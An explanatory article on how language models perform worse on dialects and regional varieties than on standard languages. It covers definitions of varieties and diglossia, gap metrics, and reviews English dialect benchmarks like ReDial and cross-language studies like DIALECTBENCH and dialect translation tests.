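# Equal Performance of Language Models Across Dialects and Regional Varieties

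## What language varieties are and what a performance gap is

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. People write to them in many forms of the same language, and the models do not handle all of those forms equally well. In the best-known case, models answer less accurately when a question is written in African American Vernacular English than when it is written in Standard American English. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) still found this difference in models as recent as GPT-5.5. A model with equal performance would give answers of the same quality whichever form of the language a person used.

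English is an unusual language to generalise from, because the web contains far more text in English than in any other language. This leaves open whether the same performance gap appears between the dialects and regional varieties of other languages, such as Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, German, Spanish or Vietnamese, and, if it does, how to track progress toward closing it from one generation of models to the next.

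### Varieties, standards and dialects

Linguists use *variety* for any form of a language that belongs to a region or a group. Egyptian Arabic is a variety of Arabic, Mexican Spanish is a variety of Spanish, and the German of a Berlin newsreader is a variety too. The *standard variety* is the one that schools, government and publishers support. *Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026) draws on older sociolinguistic work to describe four features of a standard: it applies across regional borders, people where it applies regard it as the best form of the language, written norms fix its rules, and institutions enforce them. These features concern status and do not make the standard more regular or logical than other varieties. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) opens by stating that every natural variety is systematic and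 rule-governed, including the African American Vernacular English that a California school board had just decided to take into account in its teaching.

In ordinary use, *dialect* means a language variety without official backing. Most research on language models uses the word this way, although linguists often count the standard variety as a dialect too.

Whether two varieties count as dialects or as separate languages depends as much on politics as on grammar. Speakers of different Chinese "dialects" cannot understand each other, as the Linguistic Society of America pointed out, while Swedes and Norwegians generally can but are counted as speaking different languages. A border can change the number of recognised languages without changing how anyone speaks. *Pluricentric languages*, a 2020 handbook chapter by Norrby, Lindström and colleagues, describes how Serbo-Croatian has been dividing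 into Serbian and Croatian since Yugoslavia collapsed, though speakers of the two still understand each other. In the Torne Valley, people on both sides of the Swedish-Finnish border speak closely related varieties. Sweden recognises the variety on its side as a minority language, Meänkieli, while the one in Finland counts as a dialect of Finnish.

Anyone who designs a test has to decide which varieties to compare, so they need some way to handle the dispute over what counts as a language and what counts as a dialect. *DIALECTBENCH* (Faisal, Ahia and colleagues, 2024) avoids the dispute by calling them all varieties. It uses family trees from a linguistic database to group 281 varieties into 40 clusters, each containing varieties that share a near ancestor. Within each cluster, it compares the other varieties with one well-resourced member, usually the one with the most speakers. The variety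 that others are compared with is called the *reference variety*. Researchers usually choose the standard variety as the reference, but they can choose another.

### Three situations that shape the tests

Written Arabic differs so much from the Arabic people speak at home that children have to learn the written form at school. Ferguson (1959), in *Diglossia*, gave this arrangement its English name. A *diglossic* community has its ordinary dialects and also a very different, highly codified variety with a respected literature. People learn this variety mainly through formal education, and nobody uses it for everyday conversation. Ferguson called it H, for high, and the dialects L, for low. People use H in sermons, university lectures and newspaper editorials, and L with family and friends, when instructing waiters, and in radio soap operas. Even common words differ between Classical Arabic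 and the Arabic of Cairo: "shoe" is *hidhā'un* in the first and *gazma* in the second, "nose" is *anfun* and *manakhir*, and "now" is *al-āna* and *dilwa'ti*. H had a fixed spelling, but when Ferguson wrote, L had none that everyone accepted.

This complicates testing, because exam questions are normally written in H, and few Egyptians would ever meet one in Cairo Arabic. Ferguson even observed that many speakers preferred to hear a lecture or a political speech in H when they would have understood it better in L. In 1959 even a personal letter called for H, but *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* (Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen, 2023) points out that Arabic speakers now often write their own dialects in casual messages online. A question to a chatbot is probably closer to one of those messages than to an editorial.

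Spanish is different because it is *pluricentric*, meaning that it has several national standards. Spain, Mexico and Argentina each have their own schools, press and educated usage, and the standard in each country is close to what many people there speak at home. The usual definition, which Norrby and colleagues take from the linguist Michael Clyne, requires "several interacting centres", each with a national variety that has at least some codified norms of its own. Rudolf Muhr's version, which the web page *What is a pluricentric language?* reproduces, also requires official status in at least two nations. Portuguese is pluricentric too, with one standard in Portugal and another in Brazil, and so is Chinese, with standards in mainland China, Taiwan and Singapore.

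The differences between such standards are often small, limited to particular words and a few points of grammar. Spaniards address a group of friends as *vosotros* and Latin Americans as *ustedes*. A bus is *autocarro* in Lisbon and *ônibus* in São Paulo. In much formal prose the differences hardly show. *Teaching a Multilingual Translation Model Regional Varieties* (2026) reports that only 5.6% of the sentences selected from the web for Latin American Spanish had an explicit regional feature, because web news rarely mentions things whose names vary by region, such as peanuts or parking. So a test on general topics might miss the differences entirely, and a test author from the dominant country might not notice them either. Norrby and colleagues cite interviews in which 40% of participants from Sweden said they were unfamiliar with the Swedish spoken in Finland, whereas only 3% of Finland's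 Swedish speakers said the same about Sweden's.

Bavarian and the regional dialects of Bengali are a third case. A written standard exists and some people speak something close to it at home, but the local dialects have no settled spelling. Platzgummer and colleagues describe South Tyrol, a mostly German-speaking province in northern Italy, where about 300,000 people use a dialect of the Bavarian group as their main everyday language. They write formal texts in Standard German and WhatsApp messages in the dialect, often borrowing spelling habits from the standard. One word can have several spellings, none of them wrong. Whoever writes a test in such a dialect has to choose one, and a model may then fail on a word it would have handled in another spelling. The international list of language codes also has an entry for Bavarian as a whole but none for this dialect, so a good score in "Bavarian"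 doesn't show how well a model handles the dialect of South Tyrol.

A language can fit more than one of these situations. German fits all of them: it has diglossia in Switzerland, separate national standards in Germany and Austria, and local dialects across the whole area. Scholars disagree about Bengali. Ferguson gave the Bengali of Calcutta as an example of an ordinary standard, one that part of the population speaks naturally, while Kantharuban and colleagues treated Bengali as heavily diglossic and compared its written and spoken forms rather than comparing regions. A gap between Calcutta and Chittagong is a different measurement from a gap between writing and speech, even if both are called a dialect gap in Bengali.

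### What the models learn from

Training begins with an enormous amount of text, mostly from web pages. Software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a stretch of text, and the training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. If that token had probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and large when p is close to 0. The procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to reduce the average penalty over all the text. A variety that makes up a tiny share of the text contributes a tiny share of that average, so the model gets little training on it and handles it adequately mostly to the extent that it resembles something common in the text. Later stages of training turn the predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

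Most web text is in standard varieties. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes an open collection of web text with 61,977,525 documents in Standard Arabic, 2,365,405 in Moroccan Arabic and 853,290 in Egyptian Arabic. That is about 73 Standard Arabic documents for each Egyptian one, although Egypt has more than 100 million people and people don't speak Standard Arabic at home. The counts are rough because software assigns each page's variety and can be wrong, but an error large enough to reverse the imbalance seems very unlikely. Spanish has a single entry of 441 million documents, which isn't divided by variety. Dividing it would be difficult because web pages rarely record where their authors come from. One group of translation developers found that their classifier separated two varieties of Spanish almost perfectly when it averaged over whole websites, but did little better than chance on single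 sentences.

The imbalance dates back to universal schooling, which taught whole populations to write one form of their language. Textbooks, official documents and academic papers then appeared in that form. Platzgummer and colleagues argue that this history produced the uniform text that made it possible to train language models. They add that people who assemble training text often leave out dialects on purpose.

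### Benchmarks and the gap

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with agreed answers and a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare models. Many benchmarks consist of exam-style multiple-choice questions. With four options, random guessing gets about 25% right, which is called the *chance level*. The large multilingual benchmarks have mostly used the standard variety of each language, as Faisal and colleagues complain, so they cannot show differences in performance between varieties of the same language.

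Researchers have mainly used two designs to reveal a performance gap. A *parallel test* puts the same questions, with the same correct answers, in several varieties. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) follows this design by applying the grammatical rules of other English varieties to existing exam and quiz questions in Standard American English. Because both versions of a question test the same knowledge, if a model answers correctly in the standard variety but not in the dialect, the wording is the likely cause. The weakness of this design is that its results depend on how well the questions are rewritten.

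A *regional-knowledge test* asks about words or usages that belong to a place, so each region has its own questions or its own answers. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) collects words from the dialect of Mainz, a city on the Rhine, with their meanings, and tests whether models can explain each word and produce the word for a given meaning. Current models did badly at both. A result like this shows that a model doesn't know the dialect's vocabulary, but it doesn't show that the model would fail a Mainz speaker who asked about taxes in a sentence with one local word.

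The *gap* is a model's score in the reference variety minus its score in another variety of the same language, in percentage points. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly in the standard and 72% in the dialect. The gap is 80 − 72 = 8 points. The *relative gap* divides this by the score in the reference variety: 8 ÷ 80 = 0.10, so the model has lost 10% of what it could do in the standard. Faisal and colleagues use the relative form, which in their notation is

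G(u, v) = (S(u) − S(v)) / S(u),

where S(u) is the score in the reference variety u and S(v) the score in the variety v. A gap of 8 points is a larger relative loss for a weak model than for a strong one: a fall from 40% to 32% takes away a fifth of the score. Both figures can be negative, when a model does better in the dialect, unless the researchers rule that out by their choice of reference. In their translation tests Kantharuban and colleagues measured each variety against whichever one scored best in its language, and no variety can beat the best. How to combine the gaps of many varieties into one figure, by an average or by the worst case, is a separate problem.

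A *language gap* is the difference between a model's scores in two languages. It has some of the same causes as a gap between varieties of one language. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's August 2026 post *How well does AI speak your language?*, while the languages of poorer countries are scarce online even when hundreds of millions speak them. But the two gaps can change independently, and the literature does not name them consistently. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) credits Kantharuban and colleagues with the term "dialect gap" for differences between varieties of one language, while Platzgummer and colleagues use it for the shortfall of a dialect against English. If the invented model above scored 90% in English, 80% in Standard Arabic and 72% in Egyptian Arabic, its dialect gap would be 8 points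 in the first sense and 18 in the second. Raising both Arabic scores by 8 points would reduce the second gap to 10 points but leave the first at 8.

### Who is affected

People who cannot easily switch to the standard lose most, for instance because they had little schooling in it, and in a diglossic country people learn the standard at school. Others can switch but have to do so every time, which Kantharuban and colleagues describe as masking one's natural speech, a practice they say harms mental health and sense of identity. Platzgummer and colleagues worry about public services in particular, because an automated system that an authority uses to deal with citizens may misunderstand or ignore those who write in dialect. They also note that the same request can cost more in a dialect, since software tends to cut unfamiliar words into more tokens and companies often charge by the token. The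 effect is uneven, at least in English, where Yang found that Appalachian, African American and Chicano English took more tokens than the standard, and Indian and Singaporean English took fewer.

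## The gap in accuracy measured for English dialects

The best evidence that models answer less accurately in a dialect comes from questions that dialect speakers wrote. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2025) hired 13 speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) to rewrite 1,216 prompts from seven existing benchmarks. The resulting parallel test, ReDial, has 314 programming tasks, 300 mathematics word problems, 362 logic puzzles and 240 planning problems. A planning problem lists the steps of a job, how long each takes and which must come before others, and the model has to work out the shortest possible total time.

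### ReDial

The speakers had to write what sounded natural and leave numbers, units, names and code unchanged. For example, "How much money is John missing if he has $50" became "How much money John be missin' if he got $50". A second speaker then checked each rewrite for naturalness, and people who don't speak AAVE checked that no information was lost. Lin and colleagues also blocked copy and paste on the writing platform to discourage the writers from using a chatbot.

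On average, the 13 models tested in late 2024 solved 59.7% of the standard prompts and 52.9% of the AAVE ones, a gap of 6.8 points, or 11% in relative terms. Every model did worse in AAVE, and the difference was statistically significant for all but Llama 3 8B. The table gives the results for eight of the models.

| Model | Standard (%) | AAVE (%) | Gap, plain question | Gap, told to think step by step |
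|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | 67.8 | 61.2 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.1 | 46.0 | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9 | 48.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.8 | 27.4 | 11.4 | 8.6 |

Planning problems, a fifth of the test, account for about 9 points of GPT-4o's 11.6-point gap. Its accuracy on them fell from 78.3% with the standard wording to 31.2% with the AAVE wording. On the other 976 pairs, its gap was about 3 points. When Lin and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, the planning gap shrank from 47 points to 10. The AAVE wording may have led GPT-4o to answer at once, while the standard wording led it to write out the steps first.

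The same instruction narrowed the gap for five of the 12 models that received it and widened it for the other seven. Lin and colleagues also tried telling models to rephrase the question in standard English before answering. This raised scores on both versions, but the AAVE scores were still lower than the models' scores on the standard prompts without any help, and the longer answers cost more. Among the strong models, o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before it answers, had the smallest gap.

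Some of the lost points may have little to do with reasoning. The speakers rewrote the whole prompt, including the instructions for presenting the answer, and a script graded the answers. GPT-4o sometimes treated *you gon' write a python function, python_function* as a general remark instead of an instruction to give the function that name. A correct program fails the test if its function has the wrong name. This could also explain why Phi-3 Small, a Microsoft model, fell from 63.3% to 16.7% on one set of programming tasks but only from 84.0% to 79.3% on one set of word problems.

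Other features of ReDial could make the gap look smaller than it is for many speakers. The writers started with the standard text in the editing box, which probably kept their versions close to it. The 11 writers who reported their backgrounds were between 23 and 35 and had university degrees.

### Grammar rules

Hiring speakers is slow and expensive, so most other tests use software to do the rewriting. The program Multi-VALUE applies grammatical rules from the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE), a database of features linguists have recorded in 77 varieties. For African American English, the program changes "She is always studying" to "She always be studying".

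*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, a paper from Cornell and Apple, used this program to put three sets of questions into six varieties of English: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google), SciQ (science exams) and MMLU (exams in 57 subjects). It tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini. In African American English, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points on BoolQ, 0.7 on SciQ and 2.3 on MMLU. In Singaporean English it fell by 3.1, 1.6 and 2.8. The losses were smallest on SciQ, where GPT-4o-mini answered 97.7% of questions correctly in standard English and where the supporting text stayed in standard English.

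These losses are much smaller than the paper's headline figure of 20%, which comes from a second calculation that keeps only the questions a model answered correctly in standard English. The model's score in standard English is then 100% by construction, and its score in a dialect cannot be higher. For example, Gemma 2B scored 34.1% on MMLU in standard English, not far above the chance level of 25%, so many of its correct answers must have been lucky guesses. Its answers were unstable, and in Singaporean English it lost 21.6% of the correct ones, about 850 questions. But it gained about as many others, so its overall score was again 34.1%.

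The calculation on all questions has a different flaw. The Chicano English rules changed only 6,772 of the MMLU questions, but the researchers compared GPT-4o-mini's score on those with its Standard English score on all 11,672. The resulting gap of 6.1 points was the largest for any of the six varieties. Yet among the questions that GPT-4o-mini had answered correctly in Standard English, the Chicano English rewrites lowered its accuracy the least. The questions that the rules changed were probably harder than the rest in any variety.

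Three dialect rules accounted for most of the loss in accuracy: using *y'all* for *you*, leaving out *is* or *are* before a noun, and using *it* where standard English uses *there*, as in *it's a problem with the car*. Each explained at least 45% of the total loss on the questions where it applied. Leaving out *the* rarely lowered accuracy.

Rewriting text by rule can inflate a gap, because Multi-VALUE deliberately uses rare features more often than speakers do. It can also hide a gap, because it changes grammar but not vocabulary or turns of phrase. Lin and colleagues compared this method with rewriting by speakers by applying Multi-VALUE to the standard English half of ReDial. Accuracy fell as they added more AAVE features, but even at the highest setting, four of the five models lost less accuracy than they did on the speakers' versions.

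### Rewriting by a language model

*EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite text from 12 datasets in African American, Indian, Jamaican, Chicano and colloquial Singaporean English, giving it three examples of each dialect from eWAVE. Native speakers rated 120 of the rewrites, and the averages for faithfulness, fluency and formality were all at least 6.02 out of 7. Gupta and colleagues then discarded every rewrite that shared too many word sequences with its original. This makes the test harder but less typical of each dialect, because the remaining rewrites are the ones furthest from standard English.

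Gupta and colleagues measured some large gaps. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-v3's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 51.3% in Singaporean English, or from 90.2% to 78.4% when it reasoned step by step. But on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the same model scored higher in AAVE (86.5%) than in standard English (74.3%) with step-by-step reasoning. AAVE is unlikely to make programming easier, so the rewriting or the grading must have changed something else, perhaps by making a vague task clearer. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless summarise their results, which cover seven models in the published version, as consistent underperformance in dialect.

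*Trans-EnV*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, is the broadest test in English. They rewrote six datasets in 38 varieties of English: 18 dialects and 20 learner Englishes, such as that of an intermediate student whose first language is Turkish. GPT-4 wrote instructions for applying each grammatical feature, a second model applied the features one at a time, and a third checked after each change that the meaning had not changed. They tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini.

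Averaged over the 18 dialects, most of the gaps are small. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 90.9% in standard English to 88.7% in the dialects on MMLU, and from 96.1% to 94.0% on GSM8K. DeepSeek-R1-70B did slightly better in the dialects on MMLU, with 84.8% against 84.3%. The exception is WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can decide which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on it fell from 91.1% to 79.4% in the dialects, and to about 45% in the learner Englishes.

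Guessing would score 50% on WinoGrande, so confusion alone can't explain a score of 45%. The answer often depends on a single word. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", changing *big* to *small* makes *it* refer to the suitcase instead of the trophy. A rewrite that simplifies or drops the deciding word can reverse the right answer or leave the question without one. The same thing probably happened in *EnDive*, where DeepSeek-v3 fell from 88.4% to 51.6% on a similar pronoun task in AAVE.

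Lee and colleagues checked whether their rewrites kept the original meaning. Three graduate students trained in English grammar judged 88% of a sample of 150 rewrites valid. In a separate sample, about one in six of the changes the checking model approved had altered the meaning. In one learner version, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" became "Joe has twice many car Robert". Such errors inflate the measured gap and could account for all of a 2-point gap. Another bias shrinks the gap, because the dialect rewriting left about 29% of the MMLU questions unchanged, and those questions can't show a gap.

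### Newer models, and tests with little or no gap

Yang repeated the ReDial experiment in 2026 with newer models, using a version with errors in the questions corrected, duplicates removed and every task made multiple choice. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 91.1% in standard English and 88.0% in AAVE, a difference of 37 questions out of 1,200. It made about a third more errors in AAVE. Without this reasoning, the gap was 3.7 points. The other seven models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families, had gaps between 1.5 and 5.7 points with reasoning. OpenAI has released newer models since.

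Whether this counts as progress depends on which earlier model is the baseline. Nothing in Yang's results resembles GPT-4o's collapse on planning, where GPT-5.5 dropped from 96.4% to 92.9%. But o1 already had a gap of 2.6 points in 2024, and GPT-5.5's is no smaller. The two versions of the test also differ in ways that affect the comparison. Choosing the right program from a list is easier than writing one, and Yang added the instructions for the programming tasks separately, so misreading an instruction in dialect could no longer make a correct answer fail.

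One of the clearest results showing little gap comes from a different task, finding the documents that match a query. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) measures performance by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the first relevant document tops the list, ½ when it comes second, and so on, averaged over all queries. For the strongest systems, the penalty for queries in naturally written African American English was within 0.015 of zero. Translating 647 such queries into mainstream English made no clear difference to three of the systems but did affect others, including BM25, an older method that matches words literally. Machine-made rewrites produced a more consistent gap, but one of them begins "Hi She have a problem with for me gum", which is hard to recognise as any variety of English.

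### Rewording without dialect

All these tests change the wording of a question, and models are sensitive to wording even within standard English. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, lost 6 to 10 points of accuracy on ordinary paraphrases of school science questions, with no dialect involved. The average gap on ReDial was 6.8 points, and Mistral 7B's was 8.3. For a model of that size, rewording alone could account for the whole ReDial gap. Larger models may be less sensitive to rewording, but a dialect study has to test this.

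The dialect studies include some controls. Lin and colleagues used *perplexity*, the exponential of the average penalty −log p per token, to measure how unexpected a text is to a model. For Llama 3.1 70B, the standard prompts had a perplexity of 9.4 and the AAVE prompts 17.5. The researchers then added typing errors to the standard prompts until these were as unexpected as the AAVE ones, and the two larger models they tried this on still did worse in AAVE. Yang ran a similar check on small open models and found that AAVE lowered scores by 3.1 points on average, while scrambled characters and translation into other languages lowered them by between 0.04 and 1.2 points.

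So odd-looking text doesn't fully explain the gap. But a typing error doesn't change word order or word choice, while a person rewriting a question may reorder it, add asides and drop a phrase that had helped the model. Neither study measured the effect of such changes within standard English.

Another approach is to remove the cases where translation shifted the meaning. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used a model to translate real tweets into standard English and back, then asked six open models to label the mood of each version. It kept only the tweets whose label was the same after the round trip and whose back-translation native speakers found natural. Gemma 3 gave the dialect and standard versions the same label 84.9% of the time before this filter and 86.6% after it, so most of the disagreement remained. Since the tweets had no agreed correct label, this shows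 that the model's answers change between varieties, but not which answers are worse.

A control for rewording would include a second standard version of each question. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes one method, in which a model writes five paraphrases of each question, the answer options keep their order, and a check confirms that the meaning is the same. For a dialect test, it would be better to have the same people write both the dialect version and a new standard one, with equal freedom to depart from the original. The two versions should also be similar in length, because extra words alone might widen the gap. In *Trans-EnV*, the gap on MMLU was 0.7 points for the shortest quarter of the questions and 2.9 for the longest.

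With that control in place, the gap splits into two parts:

S(reference) − S(dialect) = [S(reference) − S(reworded)] + [S(reworded) − S(dialect)]

Suppose a model scores 80% on the original questions, 75% on the questions reworded in standard English, and 72% on the dialect versions. Of the 8-point gap between the original and dialect scores, 5 points come from rewording alone and only 3 from the dialect.

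A replication in Arabic, Bengali or German would therefore need to show a drop on the same questions with the same answers, and speakers would need to confirm that the dialect versions are natural and keep the same meaning. The last term of the equation, the dialect's own share of the gap, would also need to be clearly above zero. If the effect is about 3 points, as with GPT-5.5, a test of 200 questions would have to detect a difference of six questions. ReDial meets the first two conditions, but its only control is typing errors, so the dialect's own share is uncertain even in English.

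## Older test sets pooled across many languages

The first studies of dialect gaps across many languages had no parallel test made for the purpose. Faisal et al. and Kantharuban et al. pooled published dialect data and used it to test systems that are now several generations old. Both groups measured large gaps, but the data for different varieties often came from different kinds of text, so dialect may explain only part of those gaps.

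### What DIALECTBENCH compared

Faisal and colleagues searched ten years of computational linguistics papers, along with online data collections, for datasets on close relatives of well-resourced varieties. They grouped the varieties into 40 clusters based on a language family tree, and some are broad. Hindi and Fiji Hindi form one cluster. Others group Finnish with Estonian, French with Friulian and Old French, and Spanish with Portuguese, Galician and Occitan. Some of the performance gaps within clusters are therefore gaps between languages rather than dialects.

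The reference variety also changes from task to task, because a dataset doesn't always include the obvious one. For Arabic, it is Standard Arabic in most tasks, Saudi Arabic in one question-answering task and Riyadh Arabic in translation. In topic classification, the High German cluster contains only Luxembourgish (the reference) and Limburgish.

Most of the ten tasks are basic steps in language software: working out the grammar of a sentence, labelling parts of speech, finding names, and sorting texts by topic or mood. Others are closer to what people ask of a chatbot, such as translating or answering questions about a passage. One task, dialect identification, asks the system which variety a text is in, so a high score on it is no evidence of equal performance across varieties. *DiaLLM* (2026) still tests models on the English part of this task, although that part has no category for Australian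 or Indian English, two of the three varieties the paper studies.

Nearly all the scores come from mBERT and XLM-R, multilingual models from 2019 and 2020 that can classify text but don't hold a conversation. They learn each task from labelled examples, which is called *fine-tuning*. Faisal and colleagues used labelled examples from the variety or its cluster where these existed. Otherwise they trained the model on English examples and tested it directly on the variety, which they call *zero-shot* transfer. For sentence grammar, only 20 of 37 varieties had their own training examples. For translation, they used Meta's NLLB model.

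Mistral 7B was the only model in the study that resembles today's chatbots, and Faisal and colleagues tested it on only two tasks, sentiment analysis and question answering. They deliberately limited their testing of large language models because they suspected the models had already seen the public test sets during training, and because small fine-tuned models still did better at these tasks.

### The gaps by cluster

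The table gives the relative gaps within clusters, in percent, for the four tasks that the paper summarises this way. A gap is negative where the other varieties did better than the reference.

| Task | Training examples | Average | Largest | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence grammar | English | 15.7 | English, 34.2 | Spanish–Portuguese, −0.9 |
| Sentence grammar | each variety's own | 26.4 | Arabic, 93.8 | Italian, 0.6 |
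| Parts of speech | English | 6.7 | English, 20.9 | Armenian, −2.1 |
| Parts of speech | each variety's own | 6.2 | Arabic, 29.1 | Finnish–Estonian, −0.5 |
| Names | English | 22.3 | Kurdish, 78.2 | Hindi, −23.6 |
| Names | same cluster | −28.6 | Kurdish, 91.5 | Sorbian, −1,162.7 |
| Topics | English | 12.5 | Kurdish, 60.6 | Norwegian, −2.2 |
| Topics | same cluster | −1.9 | Latvian, 21.0 | Kurdish, −61.3 |

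The extreme figures mostly come from models that had barely learned the task. In topic classification, Kurdish has both the largest gap and the most negative one. After training on English examples, mBERT scored 33.2 out of 100 on Northern Kurdish, the reference, and 13.1 on Central Kurdish. After training on Central Kurdish, it scored 10.5 on Northern Kurdish and 16.9 on Central Kurdish. Its pretraining data included neither variety. The English examples probably helped more with Northern Kurdish because those texts use the Latin alphabet, while the Central Kurdish texts use Arabic script.

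The Arabic figure of 93.8% comes from a single comparison. With training examples from each variety, mBERT scored 88.5 on the grammar of Standard Arabic and 5.5 on a North African collection that mixes in French and uses Latin letters. XLM-R scored 2.5 and 54.7 on the same two collections. One training run for each model seems to have failed, the North African one for mBERT and the Standard Arabic one for XLM-R. When trained only on English examples, mBERT scored 50.9 on Standard Arabic and 49.9 on South Levantine Arabic.

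The Sorbian figure has a similar cause. Lower and Upper Sorbian are Slavic languages spoken in eastern Germany, and mBERT scored 3.0 on Lower Sorbian and 38.2 on Upper Sorbian. Dividing the difference by the Lower Sorbian score, the reference, gives a gap below −1,000%, which lowers the average for all clusters to −28.6%. Without Sorbian, the average would be about +25%.

Whether mBERT found names better in Fiji Hindi or in Hindi depended on the language of its training examples. The Fiji Hindi texts are in Latin letters and the Hindi texts are in Devanagari. mBERT scored 81.3 in Fiji Hindi and 65.7 in Hindi after training on English, compared with 74.3 and 88.1 after training on Hindi.

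The near-zero gaps for Norwegian and Portuguese are more informative than the one for Finnish and Estonian, which are separate languages. The Norwegian gap is between the country's two written standards, and the Portuguese gap is between Brazilian Portuguese and other collections of Portuguese. Models already handled such pairs about equally well, which fits the small differences between a language's national standards.

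### Different texts for different varieties

English had the largest gap in sentence grammar when the training examples were also in English. The mBERT score fell from 91.6 on standard English to 69.9 on Singaporean English and 50.5 on African American English. But the African American English sentences came from Twitter, while the standard ones came from a general collection of web text. Tweets are hard to parse in any variety, and the study has no standard English tweets for comparison.

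The same problem is worse in the mood task, which covers only Arabic. Each variety has its own dataset, and only some datasets include a neutral category alongside positive and negative. Mistral 7B scored 82.2 on Jordanian Arabic, 65.7 on Standard Arabic and 50.0 on Egyptian Arabic. If these differences were due to dialect, Jordanian would be much easier for the model than Standard Arabic. The model scored 0 on South Levantine Arabic, which looks more like a mismatch in the labels than a failure to understand every sentence.

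The test sets vary in size as much as in content. For finding names, German has 10,000 test items and Bavarian has 100. The table lists none for Jamaican Creole English, yet the paper gives it a score of 0 and reports it as the lowest-scoring of all 85 varieties in the task.

For question answering, speakers from different places read the same written questions aloud, and speech-recognition software turned the recordings back into text. The wording therefore stayed close to the original, and Faisal and colleagues say the scores mainly measure how well models handle accents and transcription errors. Across seven Arabic varieties, mBERT scored between 76.5 and 77.9. Swahili appeared to have a 9-point gap between Kenya and Tanzania on the test questions, but the gap was 1 point on another set from the same source.

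Two of the tasks use the same questions in several varieties. The first is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and a version of NLLB translated its English questions into 38 varieties. XLM-R scored 73.8 in Standard Arabic and between 50.2 and 68.9 in the dialects. However, nobody checked the translations, and tests by Kantharuban and colleagues show that NLLB was poor at writing Arabic dialects. The second task is reading comprehension with four options, using translations that people made or checked. XLM-R got 53.6% right in English, 43.8% in Standard Arabic and 37.7% to 41.3% in five Arabic dialects. The gap of 2.4 to 6.1 points between Standard Arabic and the dialects is the most trustworthy dialect gap in the collection. It is smaller than the gap of about 10 points between English and Standard Arabic, and XLM-R was not far above chance (25%) in any form of Arabic.

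Faisal and colleagues acknowledged that a fair comparison needs "high-quality comparable data", such as the same texts in every variety, and that this was "not available at this point". Platzgummer and colleagues add that people mostly speak such varieties or write them in informal messages, and that the tasks should match these uses.

### Translating into and out of dialect

Kantharuban and colleagues chose two tasks that ordinary people already used: machine translation, in 30 dialects of seven languages, and speech recognition, in 33 dialects of seven languages. For translation, they tested Google's commercial system, the smallest version of NLLB, and OpusMT from the University of Helsinki. They scored the translations with *BLEU*, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its short runs of words match a translation written by a person.

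The systems translated much better from a dialect into English than from English into the dialect. The table gives results for Google's system. The percentage in brackets is the dialect's score relative to the reference variety's.

| Reference variety → other variety | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic → Egyptian | 47.6 → 36.4 (76%) | 22.1 → 4.8 (22%) |
| Standard German → Swiss German | 50.1 → 29.9 (60%) | 51.0 → 2.9 (6%) |
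| Brazilian → European Portuguese | 58.0 → 48.1 (83%) | 57.1 → 40.4 (71%) |
| Mainland → Taiwanese Mandarin | 35.8 → 31.7 (88%) | 20.8 → 13.6 (65%) |
| Coastal → Congolese Swahili | 50.2 → 35.4 (71%) | 42.9 → 20.5 (48%) |
| Standard Finnish → Kven | 53.6 → 22.2 (41%) | 41.2 → 5.2 (13%) |

A system that mostly knows Standard German can guess the meaning of a Swiss German sentence because many words are similar, but when asked to write Swiss German, it writes Standard German. The systems had no setting for many dialects, so Kantharuban and colleagues had to pick the closest available setting. NLLB had settings for several Arabic dialects, but it still scored only 3.1 BLEU when translating into Egyptian Arabic, compared with 14.6 for Standard Arabic. BLEU probably exaggerates these drops somewhat, because it counts unexpected spellings as wrong and many dialects have no settled spelling.

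Kantharuban and colleagues also concluded that the better systems had steeper drops, and Finnish is their clearest case. Google's system lost 31 points when it translated from Kven, a variety spoken in northern Norway, instead of standard Finnish. OpusMT, a much weaker system, lost 15. When translating into Kven, OpusMT scored 10.4, twice as much as Google's system. They inferred that more training data of the usual kind makes the dialect gap worse, because in Mandarin a gap appeared only in the system that was best at the language.

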